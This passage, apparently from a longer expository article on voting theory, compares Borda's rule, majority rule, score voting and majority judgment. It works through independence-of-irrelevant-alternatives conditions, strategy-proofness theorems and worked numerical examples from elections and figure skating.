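| Unrestricted domain | The method produces a ranking whatever the ballots | Majority rule |
| MIIA | As above | A two-round run-off |
| Anonymity | Swapping voters' names changes nothing | Borda's rule with extra weight for some voters |
| Neutrality | Swapping candidates' names swaps their places | Borda's rule with bonus points for one candidate |
| Positive responsiveness | Moving A up relative to B never hurts A against B, and if they were tied and some voters switch to A, A goes ahead | Declaring every election a tie |
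| Ranking consistency | If separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, its top candidate also wins when the groups vote together | A rule devised by the mathematician Gabriel Gendler |
| Continuity | If A ranks at least level with B in electorates that come ever closer to some limit, A does so at the limit too | Borda's rule with one particular tie broken |

The proof begins with a cycle in which a third of voters rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Suppose the method puts A above B. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three rankings in the same proportions, so by anonymity and neutrality the method must also put B above C. Renaming again puts C above A, which makes the collective ranking cyclic. The same argument rules out putting B above A, so A and B must tie.

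In this electorate, two-thirds of voters rank A one place above B, and one-third rank B two places above A. By MIIA, A and B tie in every electorate with the same gaps in the same proportions. A two-place gap therefore counts exactly twice as much as a one-place gap, although this ratio is not written into any of the conditions. If more than two-thirds prefer A by one place and the rest prefer B by two, positive responsiveness puts A ahead, as Borda's rule does.

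Similar symmetry arguments give a tie in three other cases: the mirror image of the first, an electorate in which half the voters rank A one place above B and half rank B one place above A, and an electorate split the same way with gaps of two places. With three candidates, every electorate in which Borda's rule ties A and B has the same gaps as some mixture of these four cases. To show that the mixtures also tie, Maskin adjusts each part slightly so that they all produce the ranking A, B, C. Ranking consistency then puts A first in the mixture, and a slight adjustment the other way puts B first. Both adjustments can be made as small as we like, so by continuity the original mixture must be a tie.

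The method must therefore tie A and B wherever Borda's rule does. It must also put A ahead whenever Borda's rule does, because otherwise we could weaken A's support until Borda's rule gave a tie. By positive responsiveness, the method would then put B ahead, which contradicts the tie we have just shown. Maskin extends the result to more candidates by induction.

### Three candidates and more than three

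When there are three candidates, ranking consistency is needed to single out Borda's rule. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs a rule that satisfies MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness on every set of ballots but sometimes disagrees with Borda's rule.

Gendler divides voters into two groups by the cyclic order of their rankings. The first group contains those who rank the candidates ABC, BCA or CAB, and the second contains everyone else. The rule multiplies each voter's Borda points by 2 plus the share of the electorate in that voter's group. It meets MIIA because, with three candidates, the gap between A and B is enough to identify a voter's group. A voter who ranks A one place above B, or B two places above A, is in the first group.

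In Gendler's example with 31 voters, 19 rank A one place above B, 4 rank B one place above A, and 8 rank B two places above A. Under Borda's rule, B wins by 20 places to 19. Gendler's rule groups voters by the cyclic order of their rankings and multiplies each group's lead by a weight. A leads by 3 places among the 27 voters in the first group, whose weight is 89/31, and B leads by 4 among the 4 voters in the second, whose weight is 66/31. A therefore wins by 267/31 to 264/31. The rule is contrived, because cyclic order has nothing to do with strength of feeling, but it shows that with three candidates a rule can satisfy MIIA and equal treatment without adding up places in Borda's way.

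Gendler (2025), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that with four or more candidates and a finite electorate, only three methods satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality: Borda's rule, its reverse, and a tie between all candidates in every election. If we also require that A beat B whenever everyone prefers A, only Borda's rule remains. Infinite electorates permit some pathological exceptions, but this added requirement rules them out too. Since the result doesn't need ranking consistency or continuity, a critic of Borda's rule who accepts equal treatment of voters and candidates has to reject MIIA itself.

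### Saari's earlier condition

The American mathematician Donald Saari had already proposed an intensity form of independence, and Maskin lists a 1998 article by Saari among the earlier variants of Arrow's condition. A textbook chapter, *Explaining the Impossible*, discusses the "intensity of binary independence criterion" alongside Arrow's theorem. Saari's condition is very close to Maskin's 2024 version, since it also allows the order of two candidates to depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Maskin and Saari differ mainly in how they justify it. Maskin wants to infer differences in utility while excluding spoilers, whereas Saari wants the voting method to use the fact that voters' preferences are transitive, meaning that a voter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

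Saari (1998), in *Connecting and resolving Sen's and Arrow's theorems*, argues that Arrow's independence condition discards the information that voters are rational. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Two irrational voters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a third with the opposite preferences, would produce the same totals. A method that counts each pair separately cannot distinguish these electorates, so Saari thinks we should not expect it to produce a rational ranking.

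*Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022) uses an example with six candidates to show how much information separate comparisons can lose. Ten voters rank Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred; ten rank Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann; and ten rank Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann, Barb. All thirty prefer Connie, Deanna and Elaine to Fred. Yet Fred can win a series of votes in which each winner faces the next candidate. Deanna beats Elaine, Connie beats Deanna, Barb beats Connie, Ann beats Barb, and Fred beats Ann by 20 votes to 10.

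To fix this, Saari proposes adding up the votes each candidate receives against all the others. Connie then gets 120, Barb and Deanna 90 each, Ann and Elaine 60 each, and Fred 30. These are the Borda totals, since a voter who ranks a candidate above three others votes for that candidate in three pairs. This is a good argument against voting on pairs in sequence, but it does not show that a three-place gap in a voter's ranking reflects a preference three times as strong as a one-place gap.

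### What places can and cannot measure

Borda's rule can reflect how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another only when there are other candidates to rank between them. With two candidates, it is the same as majority rule. In the earlier example of an apathetic majority, where three voters strongly prefer A and four slightly prefer B, B wins by four points to three.

Even if places in a ranking do measure intensity, majority rule may do less harm than Borda's rule. *Balancing democracy* (Nitzan and Nitzan, 2024) compares the harm each rule does when the two disagree about a pair of candidates. Majority rule's harm is the Borda lead it overrides, divided by the leading candidate's Borda points. Borda's harm is the majority's margin it overrides, divided by the number of votes on the majority's side. In one example, two of three voters prefer W to X, but X has 3 Borda points and W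 has 2, so the harm is 1/3 under majority rule and 1/2 under Borda's rule. In simulated elections, majority rule had the lower expected harm.

But the two fractions measure different things, and the first depends on how many points last place earns. If last place earned one point instead of none, as in Maskin's version, X would have 6 points and W would have 5. The Borda rankings would stay the same, but the loss from majority rule would fall to 1/6.

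### Asking voters for the gap

Under score voting, voters can show how strongly they prefer one candidate to another without a third candidate for comparison. A voter who gives A 5 points and B 1 adds four points to A's lead over B, whoever else is standing. In the example with the copied platform, C's new position would not change the point difference between A and B as long as voters kept their grades for those two.

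Supporters of score voting also deny that symmetry favours only Borda's rule. Saari argues that candidates should tie when the ballots form a complete cycle or when every ballot has an exact opposite, and that only Borda's rule guarantees a tie in both cases. On the campaign page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, they answer that his claim leaves out graded ballots and that score voting passes the same tests.

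The French economist Antonin Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, gives score voting a foundation of its own. Macé first lets voters grade candidates with any number from 0 to 1, and asks that a method rank the candidates' lists of grades in a way that meets four conditions:

- swapping voters' names changes nothing;
- if no voter grades A below B and at least one grades A higher, A ranks higher;
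- small changes in grades do not cause sudden reversals;
- a voter who gives A and B the same grade has no influence on their order, whatever that grade is.

With at least three voters, a method meets these conditions if and only if it assigns each grade a value that rises with the grade, without jumps, and ranks candidates by total value. The need to add up values comes mainly from the fourth condition, separability, which majority judgment fails.

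Macé's proof derives the values of the grades from ties between candidates. Grade 0 has the value 0 and grade 1 the value 1. A grade *z* has the value ½ if a candidate graded *z* by two voters ties with a candidate graded 0 by one of them and 1 by the other, when all other voters are indifferent between the two candidates. Repeating this step with grades 0 and *z* gives the grade with value ¼, and so on.

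The halfway grade depends on the method, and is about 0.71 for one that adds up the squares of the grades. Macé uses two further conditions to single out ordinary score voting. If two candidates tie, they must still tie after we multiply all their grades by the same number between 0 and 1, and after we replace every grade *a* with 1 − *a*. The sum of squares meets the first condition but not the second.

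For a verbal scale, Macé needs a different condition, which amounts to grade-difference independence. If a voter raises both A and B by one grade, the order of A and B in the result must not change, so only the number of steps between the voter's two grades can matter. This condition is the counterpart of MIIA for graded ballots, and majority judgment fails it too. The only method that satisfies it and the first two conditions on the list is the one that counts every step as one point.

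Suppose voter 1 grades A Good and B Acceptable, voter 2 does the reverse, and everyone else grades the two candidates equally. A and B must tie, because swapping the two voters' ballots swaps the candidates' grades. If voter 1 now raises both grades by two levels, to Excellent and Very Good, A and B must still tie. The step from Very Good to Excellent therefore counts the same as the step from Acceptable to Good.

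Macé also shows that this method closely resembles Borda's rule. If there are as many grades as candidates and each voter must use every grade once, the two are identical. Score voting removes that restriction, so voters can leave a wide gap between neighbouring candidates or none at all.

### What is one point worth?

Those who reject the sum can reply to this theorem that grade-difference independence guarantees equal steps only because it already treats a one-step gap as equally important everywhere on the scale, an assumption Balinski and Laraki dispute.

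Without that assumption, requiring a method to add values excludes very few rules. Macé points out that, on a finite scale, even a rule that gives absolute priority to the lowest grades is a sum if each step up the scale adds sufficiently less value than the one before. Under that rule, three grades of Poor beat two grades of Excellent and one of Reject. Saying that a method adds up intensity therefore means little until someone justifies the values assigned to the grades.

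Maskin doubts that anyone could measure how strongly voters feel. We can test a voter's claim to prefer A to B by offering the choice, but no comparable experiment tests whether the voter prefers A twice as strongly. Economists can measure utilities by offering lotteries, but the results reflect attitudes to risk, which differ from strength of preference and have doubtful relevance to an election without lotteries. This is why Maskin infers intensity from rankings. But Borda's rule also needs a unit of intensity, and it counts a one-place difference as the same amount on every voter's list. Rankings show only that the gap between A and B is larger on average when C is ranked between them, not that it is twice as large.

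Voters' grades are also hard to compare, because one voter's four-point gap may represent less feeling than another's two-point gap. Relative utilitarianism is meant to correct for this by rescaling each voter's grades so that the favourite gets 1 and the least-liked candidate gets 0. But this makes the gap between A and B depend on other candidates again. If a voter grades A 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0.5, the rescaled grades for A and B are 1 and 0, a gap of 1. If the voter then lowers C to 0, B's rescaled grade rises to 2/3 and the gap shrinks to 1/3, although the voter's original grades for A and B have not changed.

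Defenders of score voting can answer by defining a point as a unit of influence instead of a measure of feeling, with every voter allowed the same amount for or against each candidate. As Macé notes, the limits of the scale stop any single voter from dictating the result with an enormous grade. This definition makes the unit clear and treats voters equally, but it weakens the claim that the totals measure how strongly people feel, because a voter with a mild preference may have reason to use the whole scale.

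## The case for leaving intensity out and using majority rule

If stated intensity affects the result, voters have a reason to overstate it. Maskin and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta make this objection in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (2020). They imagine a voter who would honestly grade two candidates 8 and 7 out of 10. Under score voting, this voter gives the favourite the best chance by grading them 10 and 1. They conclude that a strategy-proof rule must use only the order in which voters rank the candidates, and they argue for majority rule.

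They class majority judgment as a variant of score voting. The median limits what one exaggerated grade can do, but exaggeration can still pay, even with two candidates:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 4 |

Under majority judgment, B wins with a median grade of 4 to A's 3. Voter 1, who slightly prefers A, can make A win by raising A's grade from 3 to 5, which lifts A's median to 5. Under majority rule, A wins by two votes to one, and no voter can gain by voting for the candidate they like less.

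Dasgupta and Maskin want a strategy-proof rule partly because a rule applied to distorted ballots does not produce the results its designers intended. Strategic voting also burdens voters, who have to find out how everyone else is likely to vote. In their example of a Republican primary under plurality rule, Kasich's supporters can stop Trump by voting for Rubio, but only if they know this and coordinate.

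### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Ranked ballots can also reward dishonest voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule for picking a single winner from ranked ballots either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ranking, provided that voters may rank three or more candidates in any order and each candidate can win under some set of ballots.

This can happen under Borda's rule. Foley and Maskin (2025) use the ballots from Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, which had three leading candidates: the Democrat Mary Peltola, the moderate Republican Nick Begich and the Trump-aligned Republican Sarah Palin. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, Begich has 211.5 points per hundred voters, Peltola 200.5 and Palin 188. If 12 of every hundred voters, all of whom rank Peltola first and Begich second,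 move Begich to last, he falls to 199.5 and Palin rises to 200, so Peltola wins with 200.5.

The theorem shows that such opportunities exist, but not how often they arise or how easily voters can spot them. It does not apply to two candidates, where majority rule is strategy-proof. Score voting and majority judgment can reward exaggeration even with two candidates, so Dasgupta and Maskin look for a result that distinguishes graded rules from ranked ones.

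### Why a strategy-proof rule ignores intensity

In their model, the electorate is so large that only the share of voters with each opinion matters. No voter is indifferent between two candidates, and the rule distinguishes only finitely many kinds of opinion, as any rule with a fixed grading scale does. They call a rule decisive if it produces a tie only in exceptional electorates. They prove that if a rule is both strategy-proof and decisive, the winner depends only on how voters rank the candidates, outside exceptional cases.

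To prove it, suppose that two electorates have the same rankings, voter by voter, but different intensities, and that the rule elects a different winner in each. We can turn the first electorate into the second in stages. At each stage, we give all the voters who share one ranking their intensities from the second electorate. At some stage the winner must change, say from A to B.

The voters whose intensities we changed at that stage share a ranking, so they all prefer A or they all prefer B. If they prefer B, they could have elected B before the change by reporting the new intensities. If they prefer A, they could restore A after the change by reporting the old ones. In either case a group of voters gains by misreporting, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

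Dasgupta and Maskin also assumed anonymity in *Elections and Strategic Voting* (2019), a working version of the paper, but the published theorem does not need it.

This theorem is compatible with Balinski and Laraki's strongest claims for majority judgment, because it assumes voters care only about who wins, while those claims concern voters who care about a candidate's final grade. The theorem also classifies rules only as strategy-proof or not, so it does not show that voters can manipulate a graded rule more often than a ranked one. With three or more candidates and unrestricted preferences, no reasonable ranked rule is strategy-proof either. Majority rule therefore has a proven advantage only when there are two candidates or when voters' preferences follow some pattern.

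### Why only majority rule survives

Dasgupta and Maskin's positive theorem concerns patterns of this kind. They call the set of opinions that voters may hold a domain, and they ask which rules meet six conditions on a given domain. Three of the conditions are anonymity, neutrality and decisiveness. The others are:

- Pareto: if every voter prefers A to B, B does not win;
- independence: if A wins, A still wins after some of the losing candidates drop out;
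- strategy-proofness: no group of voters can gain by misreporting.

The independence condition comes from the mathematician John Nash. It is a form of variable-agenda independence that requires only that the winner stay the same when losing candidates are removed. Dasgupta and Maskin note that Arrow's version would also have worked. Borda's rule fails Nash's condition, as Condorcet's example with 60 voters showed. Approval voting and score voting meet it, and so does majority judgment if voters keep their grades when a candidate drops out. Strategy-proofness is therefore the condition that rules out the graded methods.

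Majority rule meets all six conditions on a domain if and only if the domain contains no Condorcet cycle, meaning three rankings such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. There is no cycle if, for example, preferences are single-peaked, as they are when voters judge candidates by their distance from them on a left-right line. Cycles are also impossible if every group of three candidates includes one whom nobody ranks second of the three. Dasgupta and Maskin think Trump may have been such a candidate in 2016, because voters tended to rank him either first or last.

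Majority rule is strategy-proof on these domains. To see why, suppose A beats every other candidate, and a coalition that prefers B to A tries to elect B by misreporting. For B to win, at least half the submitted ballots must put B above A. These ballots come from coalition members, who really do prefer B, and from voters outside the coalition, whose ballots have not changed. So at least half the electorate prefers B to A, which contradicts the assumption that A beats B.

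The theorem's stronger half is that any rule meeting the six conditions on some domain must be majority rule on that domain. Suppose a rule elects B over A although 60% of voters prefer A. By anonymity and neutrality, it must elect A when 60% prefer B. But in that second electorate, a third of B's supporters could pretend to prefer A. Then 60% of the ballots would favor A, and the rule would elect B, as those voters want. A strategy-proof rule must therefore follow the majority when there are two candidates.

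Independence extends this result to larger elections. If a rule elected B from a longer list although a majority preferred A to B, B would still have to win after everyone except A and B dropped out. But majority rule requires A to win that two-candidate election, so the winner from the longer list must be the candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head.

Dasgupta and Maskin present this as a generalization of May's theorem to three or more candidates. In 2008 they had already shown that if we replace strategy-proofness with the requirement that only rankings count, majority rule works on every domain where any other rule works. For each rival, there is also some domain where majority rule works and the rival does not.

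### Coalitions and false rankings

The definition of strategy-proofness in these theorems covers coalitions of any size. Since large groups of voters may struggle to coordinate, Dasgupta and Maskin also prove that majority rule is still the only voting rule that satisfies the theorems' conditions when the definition covers only coalitions below some size limit, however small.

Suppose coalitions are limited to 1% of voters. If A has between 50% and 50.5% support, A's lead is below one percentage point, so the argument with swapped names needs a coalition no larger than the limit, and the rule must elect A. Now suppose A has 50.9% support and the rule elects B. If A supporters making up half a percent of the electorate voted for B instead, A's support would fall to 50.4% and A would win. Those supporters would gain by voting against A, so a strategy-proof rule must elect A at 50.9% as well.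 Repeating the argument covers every larger majority.

The theorem above assumes that a voter who misreports still chooses an opinion from the domain. This is reasonable when citizens vote on how much to spend on a public good, because each can be asked for only a preferred amount, and the median amount wins. In a presidential election, however, voters can submit any ranking, so false ballots may create a cycle where none existed.

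Maskin and Robinette (2024), in *Election Methods and Strategic Voting*, illustrate this with three American politicians:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Sanders | Bloomberg | Trump |
| 20% | Bloomberg | Sanders | Trump |
| 5% | Bloomberg | Trump | Sanders |
| 29% | Trump | Bloomberg | Sanders |

Bloomberg beats Sanders by 54% to 46% and Trump by 71% to 29%. If Sanders's supporters all move Bloomberg to last place, Trump beats Bloomberg by 75% to 25%. Bloomberg still beats Sanders, and Sanders still beats Trump, so no candidate beats both of the others. If Borda's rule then settles the election, Sanders wins with 112 points per hundred voters to Trump's 109 and Bloomberg's 79.

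Dasgupta and Maskin instead pick a winner at random from the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. In this example it contains all three politicians. They prove that the extended rule meets all six conditions on domains without cycles, even if voters can submit any ranking. But they assume that any chance of a worse result deters a voter from misreporting. The 2019 version made this explicit by requiring voters to be "sufficiently risk-averse".

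This is a strong assumption. Suppose a Sanders supporter values Sanders at 10, Bloomberg at 1 and Trump at 0. If the supporter votes honestly, Bloomberg wins, an outcome the supporter values at 1. If the supporter misreports and creates the false cycle, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of winning, for an average value of about 3.7. A voter who chooses the higher average would misreport. Whether the extended rule resists this manipulation therefore depends on how strongly voters feel, even though the rule ignores intensity.

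Maskin and Robinette propose breaking cycles another way, by dropping the candidate who comes first in the fewest different rankings, on the theory that a centrist's supporters disagree about second place. With single-peaked preferences, this defeats any coalition whose members all submit the same false ranking. But in their example, Sanders's supporters can still succeed by splitting between two false rankings.

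### How serious are cycles?

Cycles seem to be rare in practice. Foley and Maskin cite a study of 185 American ranked-ballot elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody won a majority of first-place votes. All but two had a Condorcet winner, as did all but one of 155 similar elections in New South Wales. None of these elections used majority rule, though, and voters and candidates might have behaved differently under it.

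The theorem also needs a stronger condition than the existence of a Condorcet winner. In Alaska, Begich would have beaten both rivals head-to-head, but every possible ranking of the three candidates appeared on some ballots, so strictly speaking the domain contained a cycle. Only 2% of voters ranked the candidates Palin, Peltola, Begich, and 2.5% ranked them Peltola, Palin, Begich. Maskin and Robinette extend their result to electorates with a small enough share of such ballots.

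If voters may hold any preferences, majority rule is vulnerable even to coalitions that know very little. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, consider a coalition whose members know one another's preferences but not how anyone else will vote. They compare the results that remain possible if the coalition votes honestly with those that remain possible if it submits a particular set of false ballots. The false ballots are an obvious group manipulation if either of these holds:

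- some result of honest voting is worse, for every member, than every possible result of the false ballots;
- some result of the false ballots is better, for every member, than every possible result of honest voting.

They prove that obvious group manipulations exist under every rule that meets the majority criterion, which requires a rule to elect any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. These rules include every rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The theorem holds for any election with at least three voters and at least three candidates, except one with exactly four voters and three candidates.

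The proof for three voters uses the familiar cycle, in which one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the rule elects A, the last two voters both prefer C to A. Honest voting could elect A, but if they both rank C first, C is certain to win. The same argument works if the rule elects B or C, and it extends to larger electorates split into three groups, each with less than half the voters.

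Arribillaga and colleagues also show that no coalition with fewer than half the voters has an obvious manipulation under these rules, but some bare majority always does. This makes the result less damaging, since the manipulators are a majority securing a candidate they all prefer to the one they might otherwise get. The result also gives no general advantage to Borda's rule or majority judgment, because both can reject a majority's first choice and so usually fall outside the theorem. The exception is the case of four voters and three candidates, where Borda's rule elects any Condorcet winner and has no obvious group manipulations.

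### Maskin's two positions

Maskin defends majority rule where strategy-proofness is essential, and uses MIIA to defend Borda's rule where intensity should count. Foley and Maskin credit Borda's rule with always producing a winner and taking account of intensity, but consider it inferior to majority rule in "at least one important respect", its vulnerability to strategic voting. Maskin adds that even people who think intensity has no place in elections may want to count it in welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies.

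The 2019 working version includes a theorem on both rules that the published paper omits. The theorem drops independence, keeps the other five conditions, and considers three candidates on a domain where each comes second in at least one ranking. Only majority rule and Borda's rule can then meet the conditions. They do so on different domains, because majority rule needs a domain without a cycle, while Borda's rule is strategy-proof on the cycle itself.

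Borda's rule is strategy-proof when voters may submit only the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. An honest A, B, C ballot gives A one point more than B, B one point more than C, and A two points more than C. Neither of the other rankings would increase any of these differences, so the voter cannot gain by submitting one. Maskin notes that, with three candidates, this set of rankings is essentially the only domain where Borda's rule is strategy-proof.

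Both of Maskin's positions exclude graded ballots. When defending Borda's rule, Maskin says majority judgment relies directly on stated intensities, and objects that such methods give voters a reason to distort their opinions even with two candidates. Borda's rule avoids that objection because it is the same as majority rule with two candidates. With three or more, voters under Borda's rule can overstate a preference by moving a rival down the ballot, as Peltola's supporters could have done in Alaska.

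## Does the ranking of two candidates depend only on those two?

Balinski and Laraki say that majority judgment ranks any two candidates, A and B, without regard to the others. Whether they are right depends on what has to stay the same while the rest of the election changes: the grades voters give A and B, the order in which voters place them, or only the gap between their grades.

### When the grades stay put

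On graded ballots, fixed-agenda independence means that if the candidates stay the same and voters change only their grades for candidates other than A and B, the method must still rank A and B the same way.

Majority judgment passes because it ranks A and B only by comparing their majority values. Each candidate's majority value is a list of that candidate's own grades, so it is the same in both sets. The majority gauge passes for the same reason, because its shares also come from each candidate's own grades.

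Variable-agenda independence also holds if voters' grades for A and B do not change. Removing C from every ballot, or adding a new candidate D, then leaves A's and B's lists of grades as they were, so their order stays the same.

The variable-agenda test is stricter than the fixed-agenda test. Any method that passes the first also passes the second. If two sets of ballots grade A and B identically, striking out everyone else makes the sets identical without changing the order of A and B in either, so both sets must rank A and B the same way. But a method that used majority judgment for an even number of candidates and score voting for an odd number would pass only the fixed-agenda test, since one withdrawal could reverse A and B. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) point out in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that the standard framework of voting theory starts from a fixed list of candidates,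 so it cannot express a condition about candidates joining or leaving.

Figure skating shows what happens without variable-agenda independence. From 1998 the International Skating Union ranked skaters by how many others each one beat in head-to-head majority votes of the judges, and broke ties with Borda's rule. Balinski and Laraki apply this rule to the marks that nine judges gave at the 2001 Four Continents Championships. Among three of the men, Honda beat Weiss by 5 judges to 4, Weiss beat Tamura by 6 to 3, and Tamura beat Honda by 5 to 4. Savoie, Li and Eldredge each beat all three. Had the first three skated before the others, the announced order would have kept changing:

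| Skaters so far | Borda points: Honda, Weiss, Tamura | Order of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Honda, Weiss, Tamura | 9, 10, 8 | Weiss, Honda, Tamura |
| Savoie joins | 13, 13, 12 | Weiss and Honda tied, then Tamura |
| Li and Eldredge join | 15, 14, 14 | Honda, then Weiss and Tamura tied |

Under majority judgment, the same marks give Honda and Weiss a majority grade of 10.8 and Tamura one of 10.7. To break the tie, we remove one 10.8 from Honda's marks and one from Weiss's, which gives Honda a new majority grade of 10.7 and Weiss 10.6. The order is Honda, Weiss, Tamura, regardless of who else skates.

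Some rules violate the condition more severely than others. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measure this by removing each candidate in turn and counting how many swaps of neighbouring candidates it takes to turn the old order of the remaining candidates into the new one. A rule scores 1 if no removal changes the order of the others and 0 if every removal reverses it. They tested five ranked-ballot rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections, and Borda's rule scored highest. Majority judgment and score voting would score 1 on any set of graded ballots, because removing a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' grades.

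### Same orders, different grades

Arrow's version of fixed-agenda independence is stricter, because only the order in which each voter puts A and B may count. Three voters are enough to show that majority judgment fails it:

| | First set: A | First set: B | Second set: A | Second set: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Majority grade | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

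In both sets, voter 1 prefers A, and voters 2 and 3 prefer B. Yet B wins the first election with a median grade of 3 to A's 2, and A wins the second with a median grade of 4 to B's 3.

No change to the tie-break or the scale could make majority judgment meet Arrow's independence condition. If it did, then by May's theorem it would have to follow the majority on every pair of candidates, even when those majorities form a cycle, and majority judgment never produces a cycle.

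Score voting also violates Arrow's condition. In the first set, A and B tie with 8 points each. If voter 1 lowers B's score from 3 to 2, A wins by 8 to 7. If voter 1 instead lowers A's score from 5 to 4, B wins by 8 to 7. Voter 1 prefers A to B in all three cases.

Some theorists have weakened Arrow's condition without bringing in intensity. Under Holliday and Pacuit's Coherent IIA, A may stop defeating B if the ballots contain new or stronger majority cycles involving the two, but B may not start defeating A while every voter still orders them as before. Majority judgment fails even this condition, because in the example the result reverses with only two candidates and no cycle.

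Balinski and Laraki accept this failure and explain why it occurs. Suppose we relabel the grades without changing their order. Majority judgment gives the same ranking if we relabel every voter's grades in the same way, but the ranking can change if we relabel each voter's grades differently, as it did when voter 3's grades went from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. Arrow's condition in effect requires the ranking to stay the same even then. No reasonable method can meet this requirement, so Balinski and Laraki read the theorem as proof that voters need a common language.

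### Same gaps, different results

Grade-difference independence, which Macé used to single out score voting, lies between the two versions of the fixed-agenda condition. It requires the ranking of A and B to depend only on how many grades apart each voter places them and which one the voter grades higher.

The example also shows that the winner can change when each voter's grade difference between A and B stays the same. In both sets, voter 1 grades A two steps above B, and voters 2 and 3 each grade B one step above A.

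Score voting passes because A's total minus B's total is the sum of the voters' score differences. Here that sum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the candidates tie in both sets, 8 to 8 and then 11 to 11.

Majority judgment fails because raising one voter's grades for both candidates by the same amount can move one median and not the other. The first two voters give A grades of 5 and 2, so voter 3 can move A's median anywhere from 2 to 5. Both of them give B a 3, so B's median is 3 whatever grade voter 3 gives. Raising both of voter 3's grades by three steps therefore raises only A's median.

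With only two grades, majority judgment is the same as approval voting and satisfies the condition. With three grades, it can fail. Suppose three voters grade (A, B) as (2,0), (0,1) and (0,1). B wins with a median grade of 1 to A's 0. If the last ballot becomes (1,2), that voter still grades B one higher than A, but the candidates now tie because each has one 2, one 1 and one 0.

The two graded methods thus protect against different kinds of uncertainty. Score voting gives the same result if a generous voter raises every grade by one step, but the result can change if Good is given a different number of points. Majority judgment doesn't depend on how many points Good is worth, but a generous voter can change its result. Which protection matters more depends on whether we are less sure of the distances between grades or of how strictly each voter grades.

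Maskin's MIIA does not fit graded ballots as it stands, because it counts the candidates ranked between A and B. On a graded ballot, several candidates may share a grade, and A can be four grades above B with no candidate graded between them.

One translation would count the candidates graded between A and B. Both graded methods fail this condition, because the three-voter example has no other candidates and the results still change while each voter's order of A and B stays the same. Grade-difference independence is the more natural translation, because steps on the grading scale replace places in a ranking. Saari's condition translates in the same way.

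| Condition | Majority judgment | Score voting | Borda's rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable-agenda independence, if grades stay put | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Fixed-agenda independence, same grades | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Grade-difference independence | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Fixed-agenda independence, same orders (Arrow) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

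For Borda's rule and majority rule, the table uses the ranking implied by each voter's grades. Majority rule satisfies the condition in every row but may not produce a ranking.

Majority judgment satisfies an intensity-based form of independence only if "intensity" means the level of approval a voter expresses for each candidate separately. It fails if intensity means how much more a voter likes A than B, as it does for Maskin, Saari and supporters of score voting. Independence from other candidates also doesn't guarantee independence from other voters, since adding ballots that grade A and B equally can change their order.

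### Do voters regrade when the field changes?

The proof of variable-agenda independence removes C from ballots that voters have already cast. But the counting rule doesn't guarantee that those voters would have given A and B the same grades if C had never stood.

Graded ballots have an advantage here over ballots with a single name. In Florida in 2000, Ralph Nader received 97,488 votes, and Al Gore lost the state to George W. Bush by 537 votes. A vote for Nader doesn't show whether the voter preferred Gore or Bush, so we have to guess what Nader's supporters would have done without him. If they had graded all three candidates, their ballots would have recorded their opinions of Gore and Bush.

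Those opinions could still depend on the field. Balinski and Laraki say that approval voters may tick someone new when their favourite withdraws, since a ballot without a defined question invites comparisons. Voters can use grades comparatively too. Suppose three voters always give 5 to the candidate they like best and 0 to the one they like least:

| | A | B | C | A without C | B without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
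| Voter 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Majority grade | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

A wins if C runs and B wins if C does not, even though no voter has changed their opinion of A or B. The winner would still have changed if only voter 2 or only voter 3 had changed their grades.

If all voters stretch the scale like this, majority judgment becomes majority rule when only two candidates remain. The winner of a three-way race will then lose after a withdrawal if a majority prefers the other remaining candidate. In a majority cycle, one of the two losers can always cause this by withdrawing.

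The OpinionWay poll of April 2011 gives some support to Balinski and Laraki's assumption that grades are absolute. Three in four voters gave no candidate the top grade of Outstanding, half gave neither Outstanding nor Excellent, and one in five gave nothing above Acceptable. Voters who used the full scale regardless of who was running would have given their favourite the top grade, so most voters were not grading that way.

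Smaller shifts would be harder to detect and could still change a ranking. In the same poll, Dominique de Villepin ranked just above François Bayrou. Both had the majority grade Acceptable, and 40.1% of voters graded Villepin above Acceptable while 39.3% graded him below it. If one voter in a hundred had moved Villepin from Good to Acceptable because some other candidate was absent, those shares would have been 39.1% and 39.3%, and Bayrou would have ranked higher.

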